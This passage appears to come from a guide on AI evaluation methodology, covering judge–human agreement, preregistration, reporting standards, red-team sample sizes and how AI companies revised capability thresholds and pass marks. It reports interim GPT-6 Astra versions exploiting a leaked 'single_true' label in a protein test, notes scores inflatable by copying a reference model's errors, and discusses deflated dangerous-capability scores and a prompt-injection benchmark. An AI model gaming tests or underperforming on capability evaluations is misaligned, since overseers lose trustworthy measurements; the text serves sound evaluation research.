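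A verbal label can also hide a poor result. In the BLUEX v2 study, the judge's agreement with people counted as "substantial", although people agreed with each other much more. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) uses the same label for a kappa of 0.71 but gives the human figure, 0.76, next to it, so readers can see that the judge came close to human agreement. In *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), a judge agreed with people at 0.405 to 0.469 on 30 items, while the people agreed with each other at only 0.395. The label "moderate" would not show that the judge did as well as a person, or that it did so only because the people had trouble agreeing.

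A judge's agreement with people also has to be compared with the agreement between people. *AuthTrace* (2026) found a correlation of 0.78 between its main judge and one annotator, which it describes as comparable to or slightly better than the 0.74 between two language models. That comparison doesn't show how well a second person would have agreed with the annotator. A paper that gives only a label for its judge's agreement, or compares the judge only with other models, leaves out the agreement between people.

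### When a developer gains from a low score

Choosing criteria after seeing the results can also deflate scores when the developer benefits from a low one. In a test for dangerous abilities, such as OpenAI's biology tests, a high score can oblige the developer to add safeguards or delay a release.

Suppose a model's true score on such a test is 74, the mark for concern is 73 and the standard error is again 2. A single run scores above the mark 69% of the time. If the developer makes ten independent runs and reports the lowest, the reported score is above the mark 2.5% of the time and averages 70.9. A developer who discards high runs as flukes could do this without intending to deceive.

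*Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* describes its reported gains as conservative because its judges erred on the strict side, and *Damage Predicts Recovery* chose DeepSeek partly because it was less likely to credit borderline answers. Both arguments make sense when a high score is good news, but in a test for dangerous abilities, a strict judge makes the model look safer than it is. Counting refusals as wrong answers has the same effect.

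The easiest way to get a low score is to test the model badly, with its reasoning mode off, no tools or a careless prompt. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how such handicaps could add up on SWE-Bench Verified, a test in which models fix faults in real software. They start from Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% and apply nine downgrades to reach 9.9%. Six of the downgrades are estimates, and the three measured ones also switch to an older model, so the final figure is only an illustration. But the median paper in their audit shows that weak tests are common even when nobody gains from a low score.

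None of these studies caught a developer lowering a score on purpose, but an accidentally low score would do the same harm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that underestimating AI can lead to complacency and too little investment in safety. Readers of a reassuring result should look for the highest score among all the runs, the tools and reasoning settings the model had, and the score with refusals counted as successes. They can also compare the result with the scores the developer advertises for the same model. If the advertised scores are much higher on similar tasks, the safety test probably didn't bring out the model's full ability.

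## Fixing criteria in advance, and revising them when they prove wrong

The company could have prevented most of these late changes by recording its criteria before the judge scored the new model. A *preregistration* is a record of the methods and criteria, written before anyone has seen the results, with a date that outsiders can check.

Medicine adopted the practice first, and the American registry ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000, now lists more than half a million studies. Psychology followed after many of its findings failed to replicate. In one large replication project, 97% of the original studies had reported significant results, but only 36% of the replications did (Vaccaro 2026, *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*). Preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results than other studies. Preregistration probably explains part of that difference,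 though careful researchers may also be more likely to preregister.

### What the record must contain

A record binds the company only if a stranger could take the raw results and work out the verdict from it.

| Part of the record | Too loose to bind anyone | Binding |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | "Responds to distress with care" | A reply is MET if it satisfies all five lines of rubric version 3 |
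| Items | "About 1,000 test messages" | The 1,000 messages in a named file, with one reply to each |
| Tested model | "Our new assistant" | The exact version, its instructions and its settings |
| Judge | "A leading language model" | The exact version, the full prompt and the randomness setting |
| Required agreement | "Good agreement with clinicians" | Kappa of at least 0.60 on 200 held-back replies, and a false-accept rate of at most 10% on 100 bad ones |
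| Pass mark | "A high score" | The whole 95% interval of the corrected score is above 75% |
| Exclusions | "Faulty outputs" | Replies cut off by software, found by a check that runs on every reply before scoring |
| Close results | "The team will review them" | If the interval contains 75%, clinicians mark 400 more replies, once, and the model stays unreleased meanwhile |
| Dated copy | A file on the company's own drive | A copy at a registry that the company can't edit |

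The first row is the easiest to get wrong, because a construct can sound precise and still be measured in several ways. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports how often 100 groups of people reached full consensus. The rate was 24% according to the solution tracker that came with the data, 52% according to the answers people submitted, and 57% counting only members who had posted a message. In the 45 groups where every member had posted, it was 51.1%. A plan to measure "the share of groups reaching consensus" would have allowed all four figures. The researchers added the 51.1% figure after seeing the results, used it for their main comparison with simulated groups, and labelled it as not preregistered.

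In Vaccaro's template, researchers give the judge's full prompt and state what they will do if the judge refuses to answer or two judges disagree. Vaccaro also recommends keeping every input and output, in case the provider changes the model without changing its name.

The template also requires researchers to report how many prompts they tried and which models they tested before registration, and whether early results influenced their hypotheses. Readers should know if a researcher tried fifteen prompts, because the registered prompt may be the one that gave the expected answer, though trying that many isn't necessarily wrong.

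The date of a plan matters only relative to the date of the results. Gringras and Salahshoor report that the time stamp on their plan for auditing AI papers is earlier than the posting of their manuscript. That rules out a plan written after publication, but it doesn't show that they wrote the plan before analysing the data. Their plan also tied each range of possible results to a particular statement in the abstract, which few plans do. This limited how they could describe the findings as well as how they could calculate them. The invented company could do the same by writing two press releases in advance, one for a pass and one for a fail.

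A public registry such as the Open Science Framework can hold the dated copy. If the test messages have to stay secret, the company can instead publish a cryptographic hash of the file, which is a short string computed from the file's contents that changes if even one character does. When the company later shows the file to an auditor, the auditor can recompute the hash and confirm that nobody has altered the file.

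### STREAM, PREP-Eval and Evaluation Cards

Three recent proposals set out what evaluators should document, but they apply at different times.

| | STREAM | PREP-Eval | Evaluation Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | When a developer writes a model report | Before the evaluation starts, and again in the report | After results are public |
| Scope | Chemical and biological benchmarks | Any AI evaluation | Published benchmark results |
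| What it asks about advance criteria | Which results would show or rule out a dangerous ability, and whether anyone preregistered what would disprove the conclusions | A preregistered plan, with every departure explained | Little directly, since it links to preregistration systems |

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed the *STREAM (ChemBio)* reporting standard with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and non-profit groups. Under its checklist, a report should identify any model used for grading, describe how it graded, and state whether anyone compared it with human or other automated graders. The report should also state how long the developer had to interpret the results before release, and describe any notable disagreement about them.

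STREAM covers the quality of the reporting, not of the evaluation itself. A report could satisfy the preregistration item by giving the conditions that would disprove its conclusions and stating that nobody had registered them. This would still help readers judge how much weight to give the conditions. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving details that are too dangerous to publish to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and printing its statement in the report. The same body could hold the dated copy of a secret pass mark.

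*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, comes closest to what the company needs. It divides an evaluation into stages and places preregistration after the first three (goals, design and a project plan). Evaluators who discover a problem can return to an earlier stage, but they must document and justify what they change. The protocol is meant particularly for small and medium-sized teams without an evaluation procedure of their own. Carro and colleagues are wary of documents that evaluators fill in only after the fact, because they think these can make questionable practices look respectable.

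*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that collects about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and flags what is missing. It leaves plans and pilot runs to preregistration systems, because asking evaluators to fill in another form has rarely worked. An audit of the published results shows that readers usually have little to compare with a plan. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the published record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

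The company could use PREP-Eval for planning, STREAM's questions for the report and an Evaluation Card for the published score. Only PREP-Eval would have stopped the engineer in the previous section from removing faulty replies after seeing the score, or at least made the removal visible.

AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reports that a group called Evals-Consensus launched guidance in June 2026, based on a public consultation and a Delphi study. In a Delphi study, participants answer the same questions over several rounds and see the group's answers in between. The guidance recommends shared practices for constructing, documenting, maintaining and using evaluations, and for reporting their results. Individuals and organisations around the world signed an accompanying public statement.

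### Objections to preregistration

Vaccaro answers six objections. The paper covers experiments that treat AI agents like human participants, for example to see how they negotiate, but evaluators who use a judge also have to choose a model, a prompt and what to exclude.

Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that the benefit of registering an AI experiment in advance is hard to see when the experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes selective reporting worse. A researcher with a language model can try hundreds of versions in an afternoon and publish one, while a psychologist who has to recruit and pay 200 people for each attempt can't make many attempts.

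Vaccaro ran a simulation to show how much freedom that leaves researchers. It tested whether language models show *anchoring*, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it, under 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and treatment of outliers. Some combinations showed strong anchoring, some showed none and some showed the reverse. A researcher could have picked three models from different companies that all showed anchoring and presented them as a robustness check.

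A more troubling objection is that the company could test its assistant privately for a month, find a judge and a pass mark that give a pass, and then register them as its plan. In Vaccaro's template, researchers confirm that data collection hasn't begun and disclose their pilot runs. They could still lie, but they would have to make a false statement that logs or a colleague could expose.

That reply is weaker for a company testing its own product than for a university researcher, because the logs belong to the company. A stronger safeguard is to have outside clinicians write the test messages after the company has deposited its plan, so that nobody can have chosen the judge or the pass mark by trying them on those messages. Gaming is still possible, because the company could have practised on similar messages.

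The third common objection is that fixed plans discourage exploration, which has produced some of the field's most interesting findings. Vaccaro accepts the concern but points out that researchers who preregister can still report a surprise, as long as they label it as one, and can then test it in a new registered study. If the company's engineer notices that the assistant does badly when users joke about their distress, the company should report that, but not as something it set out to test.

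Researchers can also plan for revisions by using a *staged* design. Before running a pilot, they register rules for how its results will change the test. Vaccaro gives the example of adding 500 tokens of context (a few hundred words) if pilot accuracy is below 20%, and switching to harder questions from a reserve set if it is above 90%. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* similarly recommends piloting on people who won't take part in the main study, checking whether scores bunch at the top or bottom, and reporting every change made because of the pilot.

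A single registered prompt is an arbitrary choice among many, but Vaccaro also replies that researchers can register a whole set of prompts and a rule for combining the results. Vaccaro adds that publishing an experiment's code lets others repeat the final version but does not show them the versions the researchers abandoned.

### Marks that no test of that size could support

A criterion can be wrong even if it is precise and was published in advance. Sometimes the mistake can be spotted before the evaluation starts. Suppose the company adds a rule that the assistant must give no dangerous replies in the 1,000 test conversations. This rule is less strict than it sounds, because a model that gives a dangerous reply in one of every 1,000 conversations on average has a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of meeting it.

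Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a way to check such a rule in advance. Let p_u be a rate of harm that would be unacceptable and p_s a lower rate that would be acceptable. If n independent tests produce no harm at all, the odds that the true rate is p_u and not p_s are multiplied by

Λ = ((1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s))^n

The closer Λ is to 1, the less the clean result shows. If the company wants to distinguish a rate of 1 in 1,000 from half that rate, 1,000 clean conversations give a Λ of 0.61. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely beforehand would still give the higher one a probability of 38%. To cut the odds by a factor of ten, the company would need

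n = ln(0.1) / ln(0.999 / 0.9995) ≈ 4,600

conversations. For a more common harm, with rates of 1% and 0.5%, 458 are enough. Kaur concludes that current safety benchmarks are large enough for frequent harms and far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

The calculation depends on the rate of harm that the scorer can detect. The company's original judge rejected only 47% of bad replies. If it also catches only 47% of dangerous ones, the number of conversations needed rises from 4,600 to about 9,800, even ignoring false alarms. A better judge would therefore help more than several thousand extra conversations.

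### Tests that become too easy

Other criteria work when evaluators set them but stop working later. OpenAI used to test whether its models would ignore malicious instructions hidden in material from connected services. In April 2026 it reported scores of 0.649 for GPT-5.1, 0.971 for GPT-5.2, 0.998 for GPT-5.4 and 0.963 for GPT-5.5. A pass mark of 0.95 would have failed GPT-5.1 and passed the three later models, even if some of them were much easier to attack by newer methods. By September OpenAI had dropped the test because recent models had *saturated* it, meaning their scores were too close to the maximum to be informative.

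A test can also turn out to have been faulty all along. In OpenAI's protein-binding test, described earlier, the model isn't supposed to know that only one of the five proteins binds to the target. When OpenAI read the transcripts, it found that some interim versions of GPT-6 Astra had worked this out from a label in the test software that included "single_true". OpenAI's DNA test used another AI model's predictions as the correct answers, so a model could raise its score by copying the other model's mistakes.

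OpenAI gave these reasons for retiring both tests. No preregistered pass mark could have fixed either problem, and keeping the tests because the plan required them would have been a mistake.

### A 30% jump with two meanings

OpenAI's rule in the GPT-5.5 system card, that a 30% jump in the biochemistry score calls for investigation, shows how a criterion can be fixed in advance and still leave the verdict open. The previous model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, scored 30.97%. A jump of 30% could mean 30 percentage points or 30% of the old score:

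| Reading | Score that would trigger an investigation | GPT-5.5 (32.32%) | GPT-5.5 Pro (39.26%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percentage points | 60.97% | 28.7 points below | 21.7 points below |
| 30% of the old score | 40.26% | 7.9 points below | 1.0 point below |

OpenAI used the first reading when it described GPT-5.5's gain of 1.35 points as well within the threshold. GPT-5.5 Pro, which runs the same model with more computing power, gained 8.29 points, or 27% of the old score. No score in the card crosses the threshold on either reading, but GPT-5.5 Pro was far below it on the first, while one more point would have been almost enough on the second. If a future model gained 12 points, OpenAI would have to decide what its rule meant after seeing the score, which the rule should have prevented.

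The rule has another gap, because it compares each model only with the one before. If four releases in a row each raise the score by 28% of its previous value, the scores go from 31% to 40%, 51%, 65% and 83%, and no step triggers an investigation under either reading. The points version also cannot trigger one once a model scores above 70%, since there are fewer than 30 points left to gain. Also comparing every new model with one fixed older model would catch gains spread over several releases, and an absolute mark would cover models that follow one already scoring above 70%.

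The card was dated April 23, 2026. The list of biological tests in the Astra card, published on September 3, no longer includes the biochemistry test. OpenAI explains there why it retired the protein and DNA tests, but it doesn't describe the biochemistry test as retired.

### Marks and scorers that change between reports

OpenAI's marks changed over the same period:

| Test | GPT-5.5 card (April 2026) | Astra card (September 2026) | Effect of the change |
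|---|---|---|---|
| Protein binding | 50% correct | 30%, described as the past mark | More cautious |
| DNA design | 80% win rate over a free tool | 90%, described as the past mark | Less cautious |
| Virology | 22.1%, a typical expert | 31%, about the 80th percentile of experts | Less cautious |

Astra's verdicts would have been the same under either set of marks. The Astra card gives reasons for the 30% and 90% marks, but its account of those tests doesn't mention the earlier card's 50% and 80%, so a reader has to compare the two cards to notice the change. The number of virology questions also fell from 350 to 322.

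The scorer can change too. In the Astra card, OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, so readers generally shouldn't compare its safety scores directly with those in older cards. A pass mark carried over from an older card may therefore be stricter or more lenient than intended.

One change to HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health answers, shows how large the effect can be. Long answers have more chances to satisfy the rubric, so in the GPT-5.5 card the company began to subtract 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and to add points for shorter answers. It published both versions:

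| Model | Average length (characters) | Score before adjustment | Score after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |

The adjustment drops GPT-5.1 from first place to last. With a pass mark of 55, all five models would pass before the adjustment and three would pass after it. The adjustment is sensible, because an evaluation shouldn't reward padding. It also makes the newest model, GPT-5.5, look better, moving it from fourth place to third and close to the top. OpenAI rescored the older models and published both sets of scores, so readers can judge whether that matters.

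### How AI companies revised their capability thresholds

The marks above are for single tests and are based on *capability thresholds*, which are written descriptions of abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, that would oblige a company to add safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all adopted such thresholds in 2023 or 2024 and have since revised them.

OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It cut the four risk levels to two, High and Critical, on the grounds that the lower levels made no practical difference to safeguards, and it stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk. The new version also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly. When a model crosses a preset test score, an internal safety group treats this only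 as an indicator, weighs it with the other evidence, and makes a recommendation. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, objected that OpenAI had also narrowed its commitment to test fine-tuned versions of its models and had left this out of its published list of changes.

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training if a model crossed a threshold before the matching safeguards were ready. In May 2025 it had not established that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the relevant threshold, but it applied its stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule that out. Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, no longer committed Anthropic to pausing regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic instead promised regular reports on overall risk and a public list of safety goals.

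Anthropic gave two kinds of reasons. One was competition, since a pause by one developer might leave the least careful ones in front. The other was measurement, where the company said its thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than expected. Models now passed the quick biology tests, so those tests could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory studies might have settled the question, but stronger models were available by the time the studies finished.

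Google DeepMind has kept its thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels. In September 2025 it refined their definitions to separate the most serious threats from ordinary ones and added a level for harmful manipulation. It also described a "holistic" assessment that accompanies its early-warning tests and ends with an explicit decision about whether the risk is acceptable.

The case for overall judgment is strong when the tests are weak. If every new model crosses a mark, a rule that treats the crossing as decisive will classify them all the same way, however dangerous each one is. Evaluators who use overall judgment can also consider evidence that nobody planned for, such as the leaked label in the protein test.

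Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, told *TIME* that moving away from clear thresholds could have a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger grows gradually without any single moment that causes alarm. Critics also worry about who is judging, because the people who weigh the evidence work for the company that wants to release the model, often under a deadline. With a preset mark, outsiders can at least see that a model crossed it and ask why the company went ahead, but they can't tell what result would have changed a decision based on overall judgment.

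A company can reduce this problem without returning to automatic rules by keeping its preset marks as triggers for a written explanation. If a model crosses one and the company still considers it safe, the company has to explain in its report which other evidence outweighed the score. OpenAI partly does this for Astra, reporting which of its biology marks the model crossed and what OpenAI concluded from them. A company can also state in advance what evidence would change its mind, as STREAM recommends.

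### METR's dilemma

METR pointed out in 2024 that if a developer keeps using the evaluations it first committed to, they become outdated and give misleading results, but that a developer who updates them can build new ones that give the answer it wants.

The invented company faces the same choice when users start sending its assistant voice messages. The old test contains only text, so a pass no longer shows that the assistant handles distress well. But the team that writes the voice test knows which messages the assistant handles poorly and can leave them out, perhaps without meaning to. Keeping the old test would avoid that bias, but its results would be less relevant to how people now use the assistant.

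If an outdated test for a dangerous ability now flags every model, it errs towards caution, and its main drawback is unnecessary safeguards. An outdated test that misses a new danger is much worse. A developer should therefore be quicker to add tests than to remove them, and should keep running an old test for at least one more release after its replacement arrives.

### How to amend a criterion

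Since some criteria will turn out to be wrong, the plan should include a procedure for changing them. The following rules draw on the practices above:

1. The original record names the events that would justify a change, such as a pilot in which most models score above 90%, or a provider withdrawing the judge.
2. Each amendment carries a date, a reason, the names of those who proposed it and a list of the results they had already seen.
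3. The old text stays available next to the new.
4. The new criterion decides verdicts from the next model onwards. The current model keeps its verdict under the old one unless the old test was broken, in which case the verdict is "undecided" until a repaired test has run on fresh items.
5. The company scores the current model and at least one older model under both criteria and publishes all the results.
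6. Someone with no stake in the release reviews the change before it takes effect.

OpenAI's change log for the Astra card follows part of this. In an entry for September 22, 2026, the company reported that it had corrected Astra's HealthBench scores because of a misconfiguration. In another, it said it had updated some alignment tests and added Astra's results on the new versions. The HealthBench entry doesn't include the old scores, so a reader of the log can't tell how large the correction was.

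Scoring an older model under both criteria is the most informative step. Suppose the company's new model has scored 71%, and clinicians then notice that one line of the rubric fails any reply that recommends a local clinic without giving a phone number. They agree that many of those replies are good, and the company rewrites the line:

| | Old rubric | New rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's assistant | 69% | 76% |
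| New model | 71% | 78% |

With a pass mark of 75%, the new model fails under the old rubric and passes under the new one. So does last year's assistant, so the new model passes because the rubric changed, not because the model improved. Whether it deserves to pass depends on how the 75% was chosen. If clinicians chose it as the share of replies that should actually be good, it can stay, because the old rubric undercounted good replies. If the company chose it because it best separated fit from unfit versions on the old scale, it has to rise by about seven points, and the new model still fails.

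The reviewer should decide on the rubric change before seeing this table. Clinicians from another organisation could read a sample of the disputed replies and say whether the old or the new rubric line marks them correctly, without knowing which model wrote each reply or which way the change would move the score. If the company adopts an amendment the clinicians rejected, it should publish their reasons along with its own.
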